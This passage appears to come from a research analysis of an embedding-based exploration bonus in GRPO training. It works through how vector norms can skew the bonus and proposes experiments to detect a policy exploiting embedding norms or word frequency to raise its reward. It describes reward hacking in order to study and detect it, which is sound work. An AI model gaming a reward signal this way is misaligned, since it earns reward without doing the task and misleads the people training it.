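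$$b_i=h_i^{\top}\Big(\lambda I+\sum_j h_jh_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}h_i .$$

The paper doesn't mention scaling the vectors to length one, so their length can affect the bonus. If $h_i$ is at right angles to the other vectors in its group, the bonus is $\|h_i\|^2/(\lambda+\|h_i\|^2)$. With $\lambda=1$, the bonus is 0.5 for a vector of length 1 and 0.9 for one of length 3, and it can't exceed 1.

Vector length may affect the bonus more than is apparent from the formula. Each group has only eight answers, so after the group's mean is subtracted, their vectors usually span as many dimensions as they can. If $\lambda$ were negligible, every answer would then earn exactly 7/8, however similar or different the answers were. Any differences in the bonus therefore come from $\lambda$, whose effect depends on the lengths of the mean-subtracted vectors. Because these lengths are distances from the mean, an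 answer with unusually short hidden states can gain as well as one with unusually long ones.

Tuyls and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.01, so a wrong answer could gain almost nothing from it. But when all eight answers are correct, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO turns these small differences into full-sized advantages by dividing by the rewards' standard deviation. The team omitted the bonus when all eight answers were wrong because including it hurt performance.

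The trained model did well on a measure that doesn't depend on the representation. On a set of competition problems, it was as likely to find a correct answer in 80 tries as a model trained with ordinary GRPO was in 256. The evaluation used the checkpoint with the best single-try accuracy, so any damage later in training wouldn't appear in the results. The paper doesn't report how the norms changed.

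In a separate test without training, they used a similar bonus to choose varied answers from a large pool. This helped with most ways of sampling the pool, but not when a high sampling temperature made the answers very random. They suspect that incoherent answers score as novel without being correct, which resembles the noisy-TV problem.

Researchers could test directly for norm exploitation by training a small model to summarise news articles, with Contriever as the frozen encoder because it doesn't normalise its output. One set of runs would use the dot product with a reference summary as the reward, and another would use the cosine. All summaries would have the same length, and the researchers would compare the two sets at equal KL divergence from the starting model. If the policy exploits the norm, the dot-product runs should show longer vectors and a shift in word frequency without better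 ratings from human readers.

A third set of runs would test whether word frequency is the cause. The researchers would fit a formula that predicts a summary's norm from the frequencies of its words, then divide each output's dot product by its predicted norm. If the vocabulary shift disappears, the policy had been exploiting the link with frequency. If the norm still rises, the policy has found another way to lengthen the vector.

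Before training, the researchers could sample groups of summaries and compare how much the norms and cosines vary within each group. If the norms vary by 5% and the cosines by 2%, independently, the dot product has a correlation of about 0.93 with the norm, and GRPO would mostly reward larger norms. If the norms hardly vary, or don't depend on word frequency within a group, the policy would have little to exploit at the start.
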